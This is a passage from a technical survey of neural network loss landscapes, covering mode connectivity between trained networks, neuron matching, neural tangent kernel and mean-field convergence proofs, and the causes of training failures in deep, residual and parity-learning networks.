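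Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used a simpler method. They chose a curve with a fixed shape and one adjustable point θ_C:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_C + t²θ_B, for t from 0 to 1.

Each training step picks a random t, computes the loss of the network φ(t) on some examples, and adjusts θ_C to reduce it. The two ends stay fixed. The team also tried two straight segments that meet at θ_C. The table shows the highest training loss on each path, including the weight-decay penalty:

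| Network and data | Ends | Straight line | Smooth curve | Two segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (a convolutional network), CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| 158-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| 164-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 0.109 |

In the middle of the straight line, VGG-16 misclassified 90% of the test images, no better than guessing. Along the smooth curve, it misclassified at most about 7%, the same as at the ends.

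Even with a single bend, the path is flexible because the bend, θ_C, is a complete set of weights, giving the search as many adjustable numbers as the network has parameters. Such paths are not unique. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks found bends 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart.

Spare capacity seems to help connect solutions. Garipov and colleagues found that the gap between the worst loss on the connecting curve and the loss at its ends shrank as they widened a network's fully connected layers. Draxler and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ballard and colleagues in which high barriers between the minima of a network with three hidden neurons disappeared when more hidden neurons were added. They suggest that in a large network, the other weights can compensate for a change to any one of them, and that a spare neuron can temporarily replace another while two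 neurons swap roles.

### Straight paths after shared early training

The straight path between two networks can have low loss if they share the start of their training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of examples and different random changes to the images. They measured how far the classification error rose along the line between the copies, and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

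Although the copies start from identical weights when k = 0, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one trained on MNIST. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the barrier in test error disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, it disappeared when they shared the first 20%. The barrier in training error disappeared somewhat later for the ImageNet ResNet, and did not disappear within the range tested for Inception-v3, another ImageNet network.

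When Frankle and colleagues gave every copy a full-length training run after the split, the barriers on CIFAR-10 were the same, so the result isn't explained by later-splitting copies having less time to drift apart. The randomness of the first few thousand steps therefore determines which linearly connected region a run ends in, and later randomness doesn't change this.

### Matching the neurons of independent networks

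Two networks trained from different random starts usually have a high loss barrier on the straight line between them. One reason may be that similar neurons appear in a different order in each network. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if the networks are wide enough, suitably reordering their neurons would remove this barrier between most solutions found by SGD.

To test this, we need to find a good order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proposed three algorithms for doing so. Weight matching, the one later work most often uses as a baseline, looks for the reordering π that makes the two networks' weights as similar as possible, as measured by the dot product θ_A · π(θ_B). Reordering doesn't change the length of θ_B, so maximising the dot product also minimises the distance between θ_A and π(θ_B).

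For example, suppose network A has two neurons with weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), and network B has the same neurons in the opposite order. In the original order, the dot products of the paired neurons are both −1, for a sum of −2. After swapping B's neurons, they are both 3, for a sum of 6, so the algorithm makes the swap. For a single hidden layer, finding the best order is a standard assignment problem, which computers solve quickly even for thousands of neurons. In a deep network, reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. The algorithm therefore solves for one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the layers until nothing changes.

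Ainsworth and colleagues found pairs of independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier between them after matching. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues report in *BUMP* (2026) that this required layer normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times as wide as the standard ones. Later work removed the need for layer normalisation, but width still matters. When Kiss and colleagues matched 20-layer ResNets, the barriers stayed large at the standard width and at twice that width. At 16 times the standard width, moving a network a tenth of the way towards its matched partner raised its test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving it a tenth of the way towards an unmatched partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points.

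It isn't clear how much of this is due to reordering. Wider networks have more possible orders, which might make a good match easier to find. But Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that width itself may contribute more to linear connectivity than the larger choice of orders does. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because Ainsworth and colleagues constructed an example in which linear connectivity depends on the training procedure.

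Matching networks two at a time also doesn't prove the full conjecture, which requires one fixed ordering of each network's neurons that makes all pairs linearly connected at once. If we match B to A and C to A, B and C may still have a barrier between them. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes these claims and finds evidence for an intermediate one, that a single reordering can connect two training runs at corresponding points throughout training. It leaves the full claim as a conjecture for sufficiently wide networks. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, presents an algorithm that aligns several networks to a common ordering, so that the matches between different pairs are consistent.

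### Transformers with billions of parameters

Weight matching does almost nothing to lower the barrier between large pretrained transformers, even in a version that accounts for their additional symmetries. Li and Shen tested it on pairs of publicly available models with the same architecture. For Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, the barrier was 4.60 before matching and 4.75 after. For a large vision transformer, it was 6.47 before and 6.48 after.

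Learned matching, which Theus and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the loss to choose the symmetry transformations. Each step mixes the two models at a random λ, measures the mixture's loss, and adjusts the transformations to reduce that loss. The transformations don't change what either original model computes, so only the mixtures improve. Li and Shen transform both models instead of one. They prove that this allows no additional mixtures, up to equivalence. It still produces lower barriers, apparently because the search is easier.

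| Pair of models | Barrier before matching | Barrier after learned matching of both models |
|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Size alone doesn't determine the result, since OLMo and the largest Pythia model have about the same number of parameters. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initial weights and the course of training also matter.

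The barriers for language models probably look lower than they are. Li and Shen trained the transformations on a collection of Wikipedia articles and measured the barriers on other articles from the same collection. For the largest Pythia pair, the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is about 13 at both ends of the line, 9.7 a tenth of the way along, and 15.7 in the middle. The mixtures have presumably adapted to Wikipedia text in a way the original models have not. The loss in the middle is about 0.48 higher than at the lowest point on the line, compared with 0.18 higher than at the ends. The mixtures are also much worse at other tasks. On a set of science questions, one of the original Pythia-1B models answered 83.9% correctly, compared with 64.4% for the matched mixture and 35.5% for the unmatched one.

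### Different optimisers

Adding a bend to the path removes most of the barrier that remains after learned matching. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 language models, with about 30 million parameters, on five text collections. They used either AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, or Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each update matrix close to orthogonal. For pairs trained with AdamW, the barriers on the straight line after matching ranged from 0.26 to 0.45, and one adjustable bend reduced them to 0.04–0.06. For pairs trained with Muon, the bend reduced them from 0.18–0.43 to 0.01–0.06.

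AdamW and Muon produce different weight matrices. A few directions dominate in AdamW's matrices, while Muon's spread their strength more evenly. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found a low-loss path between an AdamW model and a Muon model in a somewhat larger network. The validation loss was 3.51 for the AdamW model, 3.48 for the Muon model and at most 3.55 at the points shown between them. Along the path, the weights changed gradually from one pattern to the other.

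They also proved a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer that can fit the data exactly. If AdamW with weight decay λ converges, no weight is larger than 1/λ in magnitude. For Muon, the same limit applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. In a wide enough network, the zero-loss solutions that respect either limit form a connected set. The proof merges neurons until each solution uses at most half of them, then rearranges them so that the two solutions use different neurons. One solution can then be scaled down to zero while the other is scaled up, which keeps the loss at zero. For Muon, the width must be at least four times the number of possible activation patterns, or at least eight neurons per training example when the network has one input and a bias.

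In narrow networks, AdamW and Muon can reach solutions that no low-loss path joins. Zhang and colleagues showed this using a network with two ReLU neurons and no biases. In their data, every input x comes with its opposite, −x, and both have nonzero targets. Each neuron can be active on only one input of a pair, so fitting both targets requires one neuron for each input. For the neurons to switch inputs along a path, each neuron's weighted sum for that pair must pass through zero. When one neuron's sum is zero, the other can produce a nonzero output for at most one of the two inputs, so the network misses the other target. Zhang and colleagues chose the data so that the two optimisers assign inputs to neurons differently, and every path between their solutions therefore reaches a loss of at least ½.

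### Arithmetic, images and captions

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, looked for paths between small transformers that had learned addition modulo 97. This task is a standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. They moved some layers of one network a small step towards the other, rescaled the weights to keep their spread constant, retrained briefly to bring the loss back down, and repeated these steps. In ten runs of the experiment, the loss along the paths stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%. They therefore conjecture that all parameter settings with a loss of at most 0.0015 form a single connected region.

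Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted the search to a diffusion model, which generates images of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, a contrastive model that learns to match photographs with captions. They connected one pair of each. The training loss stayed below 0.04 along the diffusion path and at or below 0.09 along the NanoCLIP path. AutoNEB's path between the same two NanoCLIP models reached a peak loss of 6.69, so a search's failure to find a low-loss path is weak evidence that none exists.

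The result depended on the order in which the layers moved and the choice of optimiser. The searches took 59 and 77 hours on one graphics card. The diffusion path stopped slightly short of the second network, but the training loss on a straight line across the remaining gap peaked at only 0.038. Despite their low training loss, models along the path generally produced worse images than the models at its two ends, by a standard measure of similarity to real images.

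### Is it all one large set?

These paths suggest that many apparent minima may be points in one large low-loss set, and that each training run reaches a different part of it. That would fit Cooper's theorem that the global minima of a network with more parameters than data form a high-dimensional set, and Nguyen's proof that every sublevel set is connected in some extremely wide networks. It doesn't fit the isolated minima of the random landscapes.

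Whether the set of low-loss parameters is connected depends on the loss threshold that defines it. The DenseNets had a loss of 0.0008, and the paths between them peaked at 0.0046 on average. The two ends of such a path are in the same connected piece when the threshold equals the path's peak loss, but they could still be in separate pieces at a lower threshold. Each path gives only an upper limit on the peak loss needed to connect its ends, so a better search might find a lower path.

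Finding low-loss paths between a few pairs of trained networks also does not prove that all low-loss points are connected. If 26% of all pairs of trained networks had no low-loss path between them, ten independently chosen pairs would still all be connected about 5% of the time. And these experiments sample only trained networks, so they miss any parts of the low-loss set that training never reaches.

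Tests for low-loss paths between solutions leave out bad minima, because researchers choose networks that have trained successfully. With the one-neuron loss (1 − max(0, w))², all successful runs end at w = 1, so there is no barrier between them, even though every negative w is a bad minimum.

Gradient descent would not necessarily follow these paths. The search algorithms are given both endpoints, while gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) traced the lowest paths it could find from local minima to a known global minimum. These paths were flat and slightly bumpy for most of the way and dropped sharply only near the end, which would make them extremely hard for gradient descent to follow.

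Conversely, training can succeed even if the solutions are not connected. For example, with the loss (1 − vw)², gradient descent with small steps reaches a solution from almost every starting point.

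## Does gradient descent succeed because networks are wide?

Two theories describe how gradient descent behaves, rather than just the shape of the loss function. In both, gradient descent provably reaches a global minimum if the network is wide enough, but the required width can be impractically large or even infinite. In the first theory, each neuron's weights barely change during training. In the second, they change a lot, and the theory describes the neurons collectively rather than individually.

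### How the errors shrink

Take n training examples and let rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on example i. The loss is F = ½ Σᵢ rᵢ². Suppose the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, so that the parameters follow dθ/dt = −∇F, which theorists call gradient flow. If gᵢ is the gradient of the output f(xᵢ) with respect to the parameters, then ∇F = Σⱼ rⱼgⱼ, and the error on example i changes at the rate

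drᵢ/dt = gᵢ · dθ/dt = −Σⱼ (gᵢ·gⱼ) rⱼ.

With the dot products Kᵢⱼ = gᵢ·gⱼ collected in an n × n matrix K, this becomes

dr/dt = −Kr.

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how strongly an error on example j changes the output on example i. The equation holds for a network of any width, as long as its output is differentiable.

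K has no negative eigenvalues. If its smallest eigenvalue never drops below some λ > 0, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt) and converges to zero. But K depends on the parameters, so it changes during training, and its smallest eigenvalue could drop to zero.

### Why the weights barely move

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that K hardly changes in a very wide network. Their network has m ReLU neurons,

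f(x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖ max(0, wₖ·x),

with output weights aₖ fixed at +1 or −1 and incoming weights that start as standard Gaussian numbers. Kᵢⱼ is then xᵢ·xⱼ times the share of neurons that are active on both examples. With many random neurons, this share is close to its average, which depends only on the angle between the two inputs. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the averaged matrix. Du and colleagues showed that it is positive if no two inputs are parallel.

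For two inputs of length 1 at right angles, λ₀ is 0.5. At 10°, it is only 0.035 because almost the same neurons respond to both inputs, so training takes a long time to give them different outputs.

The factor 1/√m in front of the sum also appears in each neuron's gradient, so each neuron moves a distance of order 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons, each moves about 0.01 and changes the output by about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If all these changes have the same sign, they add up to 1, which is enough to fit a typical target. For an input of length 1, a neuron that moves by 0.01 can switch on or off only if its weighted sum was within 0.01 of zero. Fewer than 1% of the neurons are that close to zero for each such input, so K stays almost the same.

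The weights stay close to their start only if the errors shrink quickly, and the proof that the errors shrink quickly requires the weights to stay close. Du and colleagues resolve this apparent circularity by comparing two distances. For the smallest eigenvalue of K to fall below λ₀/2, some neuron must move a distance of order λ₀/n². Until one does, the errors shrink so fast that no neuron can move further than order n/(λ₀√m). If the width m is at least of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, the second distance is smaller than the first, so the eigenvalue never falls that low.

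The theorem also covers small finite steps, and it holds for random labels as well as correct ones. In an experiment with 1,000 random inputs and random labels, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched on or off, and the largest distance any neuron moved was smaller.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The kernel also describes the landscape. Since ∇F = Σᵢ rᵢgᵢ, the squared length of the gradient is rᵀKr, which is at least 2λF if K's smallest eigenvalue is λ. A loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition in a region if

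‖∇F‖² ≥ μF

throughout the region, for some fixed μ > 0. Any point there with zero gradient must have zero loss. The condition therefore rules out spurious minima, saddles with positive loss, and slopes that become almost flat while the loss is still high.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that this condition suits over-parameterised networks (those with more parameters than examples) better than convexity does. The losses of these networks are usually not convex even close to a global minimum, because the global minima form a curved set, like the curve vw = 1 for the loss (1 − vw)².

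In that landscape, K is the single number v² + w², which is zero only at the saddle at the origin. The PL condition therefore holds everywhere outside any circle around the origin. Liu and colleagues expect it to hold over most of the parameter space in larger networks too, because they estimate that K for a network with p parameters has a zero eigenvalue only on a set with p − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole space. Their estimate is a counting heuristic and can fail for ReLU. For the one-neuron loss (1 − max(0, w))², K is zero for every negative w, which is half of the parameter space.

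Bad minima can exist only where K has a zero eigenvalue, because at a critical point the errors r satisfy rᵀKr = 0, which implies Kr = 0. K has a zero eigenvalue at the bad minimum of the wide sigmoid network with inputs −1, 0 and 1, where all the neurons have the same incoming weights, so K has rank 2 instead of 3.

The PL condition needs to hold only near the starting point for gradient descent to succeed. Along a gradient-flow path, √F falls by at least √μ/2 per unit of distance, so the whole path is no longer than 2√(F₀/μ), where F₀ is the initial loss. If the condition holds up to that distance from the start, training can't leave the region, and the region must contain a global minimum. Liu and colleagues prove versions of this for gradient descent with finite steps and for SGD. They also prove that sufficiently wide networks with smooth activations satisfy the condition in a ball around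 a random start. The landscape can still have bad minima outside the ball, so this result is compatible with the proofs that wide networks have them.

### How much width the proofs need

For 50,000 examples, n⁶ is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. The factor 1/λ₀⁴ makes the requirement at least 16 times larger for inputs of length 1. Liu and colleagues' bound for deep networks appears to grow only in proportion to n, but the formula treats the total initial error as a constant, and that error grows with n. The bound also contains the factor 1/μ^(6L+2) for L hidden layers, which is 10²⁰ when μ = 0.1 and there are three hidden layers.

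Other proofs require much less width. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved exponential convergence for networks with more than about n² parameters. For n = 50,000 training examples, that is 2.5 billion parameters, which is large but feasible. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer and the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky reduced the required width to a power of log n. Their proof uses a scaling property that deep networks lack. These theorems assume different losses and data, so no single bound is best for every case.

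*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that about log n neurons are enough for training on n examples to succeed with high probability, provided the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. The proof requires each example to have at least one neuron that is active on it and has an output weight of the right sign. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼, so all m neurons fail on a given example with probability (¾)ᵐ. The probability that any of the n examples lacks such a neuron is therefore at most n(¾)ᵐ, which is below ε once m ≥ 4 ln(n/ε).

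Each example must also keep such a neuron throughout training. Because the inputs are nearly at right angles, training on the other examples can't switch off all the neurons that an example needs. Each output weight keeps its sign if it starts at least as large in magnitude as its neuron's incoming weight vector, because gradient flow preserves the difference between the two squared magnitudes. When inputs are strongly correlated, the neurons can all turn in the same direction early in training, which stops the network from fitting the data.

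This result doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting values. But n random inputs are close enough to perpendicular to each other only if they have at least about n² dimensions. Ignoring constants, the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image provide enough dimensions for about 55 examples. For 50,000 examples, the theorem requires only 124 neurons (with a 1% chance of failure), but each would need about 2.5 billion incoming weights. Dana and colleagues also note that the default initialisation in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is very unlikely to satisfy their condition on the output weights, and they give an example in which training fails when the condition doesn't hold.

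### Lazy training and feature learning

If the weights barely move, the network stays close to its first-order approximation around the starting point θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output at the start. This approximation is linear in θ, so with squared loss, training is close to linear regression on the fixed features g(x). The loss of the approximate model is convex. The kernel theory therefore explains why training succeeds only in cases where the non-convexity hardly matters.

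Theorists call this lazy training. The hidden neurons respond to the data almost as they did at their random initialization, so the network doesn't learn new features. Whether training is lazy depends on the scale of the network's output as well as its width. If we multiply the output by a large number α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to change the output by the same amount. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a student network of 200 ReLU neurons trained to match a teacher network with three. With α = 30, the student's weights hardly moved, although the loss fell. With α = 0.1, they grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons.

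Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that networks used in practice often operate far from the lazy regime. One sign is that linearised networks often need more examples to learn a task than real networks do, as Simon and colleagues report. Another is that Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness of real networks rise, whereas a linearised network with squared loss has a constant Hessian and therefore constant sharpness. The rise was smaller in wide networks, as the kernel theory would predict. Fine-tuning of language models may be an exception, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it is nearly linear.

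Gradient descent can converge exponentially even if the kernel K changes during training, because the proof only needs K's smallest eigenvalue to stay above zero. But for large language models, this condition usually fails from the start. K has at least one row per training example, and its rank can't exceed the number of parameters. If a model has hundreds of billions of parameters and must predict trillions of tokens, K always has zero eigenvalues. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, which requires the PL inequality only while the loss is above some level ε. Gradient descent then reaches a loss below ε quickly. They conjecture that many large systems satisfy this condition until training stops.

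### The mean-field limit

The second theory divides the network's output by m instead of √m:

f(x) = (1/m) Σₖ aₖ φ(wₖ·x).

Each neuron now has so little influence that it must move a substantial distance, however wide the network is, so the neurons can learn features. As m grows, the individual neurons stop mattering, and we can describe the layer by a distribution ρ over the possible values of (a, w):

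f(x) = ∫ a φ(w·x) dρ(a, w).

Several groups developed this mean-field limit in 2018, among them Chizat and Bach, and Mei and colleagues.

The output is linear in ρ, so any loss that is convex in the output is also convex in ρ. This removes the problem with swapped neurons, because two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons have the same distribution ρ, so averaging their distributions changes nothing.

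Convexity in ρ doesn't guarantee success, because gradient descent can only move existing neurons continuously and can't place them wherever they would help. The convergence theorem therefore assumes that the starting distribution covers the whole parameter space. Suppose that training converges to a distribution that is not a global minimum. With a suitable activation, adding a few neurons with certain incoming weights and output weights of the right sign would then lower the loss. Because the starting distribution covers the whole space, some existing neurons are in a region from which their weights keep growing and lowering the loss, so the distribution can't have converged.

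Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) call these regions escape regions in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*. Earlier proofs mainly covered ReLU and, for networks with one output, bounded activations like the sigmoid. Petit et al. extend the argument to GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, and to some networks with several outputs. They also apply it to a single attention layer with infinitely many heads, which play the role of neurons. They train the product of the query and key matrices as one matrix, whereas in standard transformers the two are trained separately.

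The theorem proves that if training converges, it converges to a global minimum. It doesn't prove that training converges, or bound how long the loss takes to become small. For any fixed training time, a wide enough finite network stays close to the infinite one, but the necessary width can grow with the training time, so without a bound on that time the theorem gives no usable width. The starting condition is impossible to meet exactly with finitely many neurons, and hard to approximate. Just having one neuron for every combination of signs of 20 weights takes 2²⁰ neurons, about a million.

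Petit and colleagues cite a stronger result, a proof by Chen and colleagues that the training loss falls exponentially in wide finite networks with this scaling. The proof requires fixed output weights and linearly independent inputs, so the number of examples can't exceed the number of input dimensions.

### Deep networks and transformers

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) is an early example of work that also extends the kernel proofs to deep networks. According to Wang's *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026), such proofs typically use widths that are high powers of the number of examples and the depth.

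Wang's own theorem covers finite networks whose weights don't have to stay near their starting values, including transformers with many layers. It assumes squared loss and smooth activations such as GELU. Only one layer has to be very wide, with more than nd neurons for n examples with d outputs each. For 50,000 examples with 1,000 outputs each, that is more than 50 million neurons. Under these conditions, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate lowers the loss from almost every starting point until the gradient is smaller than a chosen threshold.

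A small gradient doesn't guarantee a small loss, though. Wang proves that K's smallest eigenvalue is positive at every step before training reaches the threshold, but it can shrink towards zero as training proceeds, and the loss can then level off above zero. Wang also proves that every critical point outside a set of parameters with zero volume is a global minimum. This doesn't rule out training ending at a bad minimum, because an isolated minimum also has zero volume, and training can still reach it from a whole region of starting points.

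Even for linear networks with one hidden layer, where every local minimum is global, convergence proofs can depend on width. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves that gradient descent with small enough steps converges exponentially to a global minimum if the initial weights satisfy a certain condition. With few hidden neurons, random initial weights may not satisfy it.

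## When does training get stuck, and which design choices prevent it?

Most networks in use train successfully, even though few meet the conditions of the convergence theorems. Failed training runs help show which design choices matter, because researchers can change one choice at a time and see whether training recovers.

### Plain networks that get worse with depth

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained convolutional networks without skip connections on CIFAR-10. A network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20, and the error of a 110-layer network stayed above 60%. Overfitting can't explain these errors, because an overfitted network has a low training error.

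The deeper networks could have done at least as well as the shallow one, because we can copy the shallow network's layers into a deeper one and have the extra layers pass their input on unchanged. Training therefore ended well above the lowest loss available.

With skip connections, a block of layers computes x + F(x) instead of F(x), so it only has to learn F = 0 to pass its input on. The connections added no parameters on CIFAR-10, yet a network with 1,202 layers now reached a training error below 0.1%. On ImageNet, they reversed the effect of depth on the validation error:

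| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without skip connections | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With skip connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The training errors followed the same pattern. Vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause, because all the networks used batch normalisation and the gradients in the plain ones were not unusually small. Tripling the number of training steps didn't help. He et al. conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but they did not examine the curvature where training ended, so the networks may instead have been stuck in a bad minimum.

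*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeats the comparison with simplified networks and ten random starts for each type. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 without skip connections, and from 0.055 to 0.083 with them. The 44-layer network without skip connections only trained with a learning rate ten times lower than the others, and these smaller steps may explain some of its increase in loss.

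### Landscape, starting point or step size

Initialisation changes where training starts but leaves the loss landscape unchanged. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) studies deep linear networks whose hidden layers have width w and whose initial weights have variance w^(−γ). In very wide networks, a random start is close to a global minimum if γ < 1 and close to a saddle if γ > 1. For w = 1,000, γ = 0.5 gives the initial weights a standard deviation of 0.18, and γ = 1.5 gives them one of 0.0056.

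Batch normalisation changes the loss landscape by dividing a neuron's weighted sum by its standard deviation over the batch. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights therefore leaves the loss unchanged and halves the gradient. At the same learning rate, these weights then change by only a quarter as much relative to their size, so normalisation also affects the step size. Kaiming He and colleagues credit normalisation and careful initialisation with making networks of tens of layers trainable at all. Their plain networks had both and still got worse with depth, so the two together are not enough.

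Sometimes only the learning rate needs adjusting. The 110-layer network with skip connections was slow to start at a rate of 0.1, so He and colleagues used 0.01 for about the first 400 steps.

Skip connections are harder to classify. In a linear network, x + Ax = (I + A)x, so adding a skip connection around each layer shifts the landscape without changing its shape. Small random weights A correspond to a plain network that starts near the identity. But He and colleagues saw no advantage from skip connections around single layers, which suggests this shift doesn't explain their results. A skip connection around two layers with a ReLU between them changes the set of functions the block can compute, and so changes the landscape too.

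### Exponentially slow training without bad minima

A good start for one target can be a bad start for another. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, considered linear networks with one neuron per layer and losses such as

F(w₁, …, w_k) = ½(w₁w₂⋯w_k + 1)².

Laurent and von Brecht proved that this landscape has no bad minima. Training can still be slow, because the derivative with respect to each weight contains the product of all the others. A standard random start draws weights with mean 0 and variance 1, whose average magnitude is about 0.8 if they are Gaussian. With 50 layers, the product of 49 such weights has an average magnitude of about 0.00002, and most draws give a far smaller product. Shamir proved that the number of training steps needed almost always grows exponentially with depth.

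Starting all the weights near 1 keeps the initial product from vanishing, but the target is −1, so the product has to change sign. As all the weights shrink together, their product gets close to zero and training becomes very slow until one weight turns negative, which also takes exponentially many steps. According to earlier work that Shamir cites, starting at exactly 1 takes only polynomially many steps if the target is positive. Shamir's experiments with 25 × 25 matrices suggest that exponential slowdown can also occur in wider linear networks.

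### An exactly solvable residual network

If each layer is a single number, the product of the layers must pass through zero to change sign. In two dimensions, a network can rotate its input instead. *Training (very) deep ResNets* (Peyré, 2026) uses this case to show that a loss landscape can have no bad minima and still be very hard to descend. The example builds on *Convergence of Gradient Descent for the training of Deep Residual Neural Networks* (Barboni, 2022).

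Treat each point in the plane as a complex number x, and let each of L blocks compute

x + (1/L)zx,

where z is a complex parameter that all the blocks share. Multiplying by a complex number rotates and scales the plane. The whole network multiplies its input by (1 + z/L)ᴸ. If the target is −x, a half-turn, the squared error for an input of length 1 is

F(z) = |(1 + z/L)ᴸ + 1|².

The gradient has length

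2 |(1 + z/L)ᴸ + 1| · |1 + z/L|ᴸ⁻¹.

The gradient is zero where its first factor is zero, and the loss is zero there too. This happens at L points, evenly spaced on a circle of radius L around −L. The only other critical point is the centre of the circle, z = −L, where each block's learned part cancels its skip connection, so the output is zero and the loss is 1.

The centre is a saddle because, at a fraction r of the circle's radius away from it, the loss varies between (1 − rᴸ)² and (1 + rᴸ)², with L valleys separated by L ridges. So there are no spurious minima, but the slope is only about 2rᴸ⁻¹. Halfway from the saddle to the circle of minima, it is about 1 for two blocks, 0.016 for eight and 10⁻⁹ for 32. With three or more blocks, the Hessian at the saddle is zero, so curvature can't be used to find a way down either.

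As L grows, (1 + z/L)ᴸ approaches eᶻ and the loss approaches |eᶻ + 1|². The saddle moves off to infinity, leaving an infinite plateau where z has a large negative real part and the loss is close to 1. Barboni showed that gradient flow from z = 0 ends up on this plateau. The gradient at a real z is real, so z stays real, eᶻ stays positive, and the network shrinks its input towards zero instead of reversing its sign. Training succeeds if z starts with a small imaginary part, but according to Barboni's equations, it takes about ten times as long when z starts ten times closer to the real line.

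The difficulty arises even though skip connections keep signals from exploding or vanishing near the start. Peyré proves that if the derivative of each block's learned function, before it is divided by L, has size at most K, the network stretches small differences between inputs by a factor between (1 − K/L)ᴸ and eᴷ. For fixed K, neither bound gets worse as more blocks are added. In the example, K = |z|, so the lower bound reaches zero only when |z| = L, which is the case at the saddle.

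*Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (2016) proves that, for linear residual networks, every critical point in a region around zero weights is a global minimum. But training can leave such a region, so *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets* (2024) guarantees convergence only if the initial loss is small enough.

The example is simpler than trained residual networks in important ways. The factor 1/L is not standard, and *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) reports no consensus on how the scaling should depend on depth. Trained blocks also differ from one another. Grimalt (2026) found in *What Extra Euler Steps Reveal About Residual Networks* that interpolating between the weights of consecutive blocks in image classifiers reduced accuracy by 8 to 23 percentage points. So the example proves that very flat saddles can exist without bad minima, but it doesn't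 prove that they slow down ordinary residual networks.

### Parity and uninformative gradients

On some tasks, the gradient contains almost no information about what the network should learn. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) chose a random subset of d binary inputs and trained networks to tell whether the number of ones in that subset was even or odd. A network with 10d hidden ReLU neurons can represent all of these parity functions, but when d was about 30, training did no better than random guessing within a reasonable time.

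With squared loss, the gradient depends on the target h only through the average of h(x)∇f(x), where f is the network. Because the 2ᵈ possible parity functions are uncorrelated with one another, the squared lengths of these averages sum to at most G² over all targets, where G² is the mean squared length of ∇f(x). For a typical target, the part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has a squared length of at most about G²/2ᵈ. For d = 30, a batch would need roughly a billion examples for this part to stand out from sampling noise.

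The gradient may be large, but it points in nearly the same direction whatever the target is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that this insensitivity to the target is the obstacle, rather than local minima or saddles. Changing the architecture doesn't remove it, because the bound holds for any differentiable network in which G isn't enormous.

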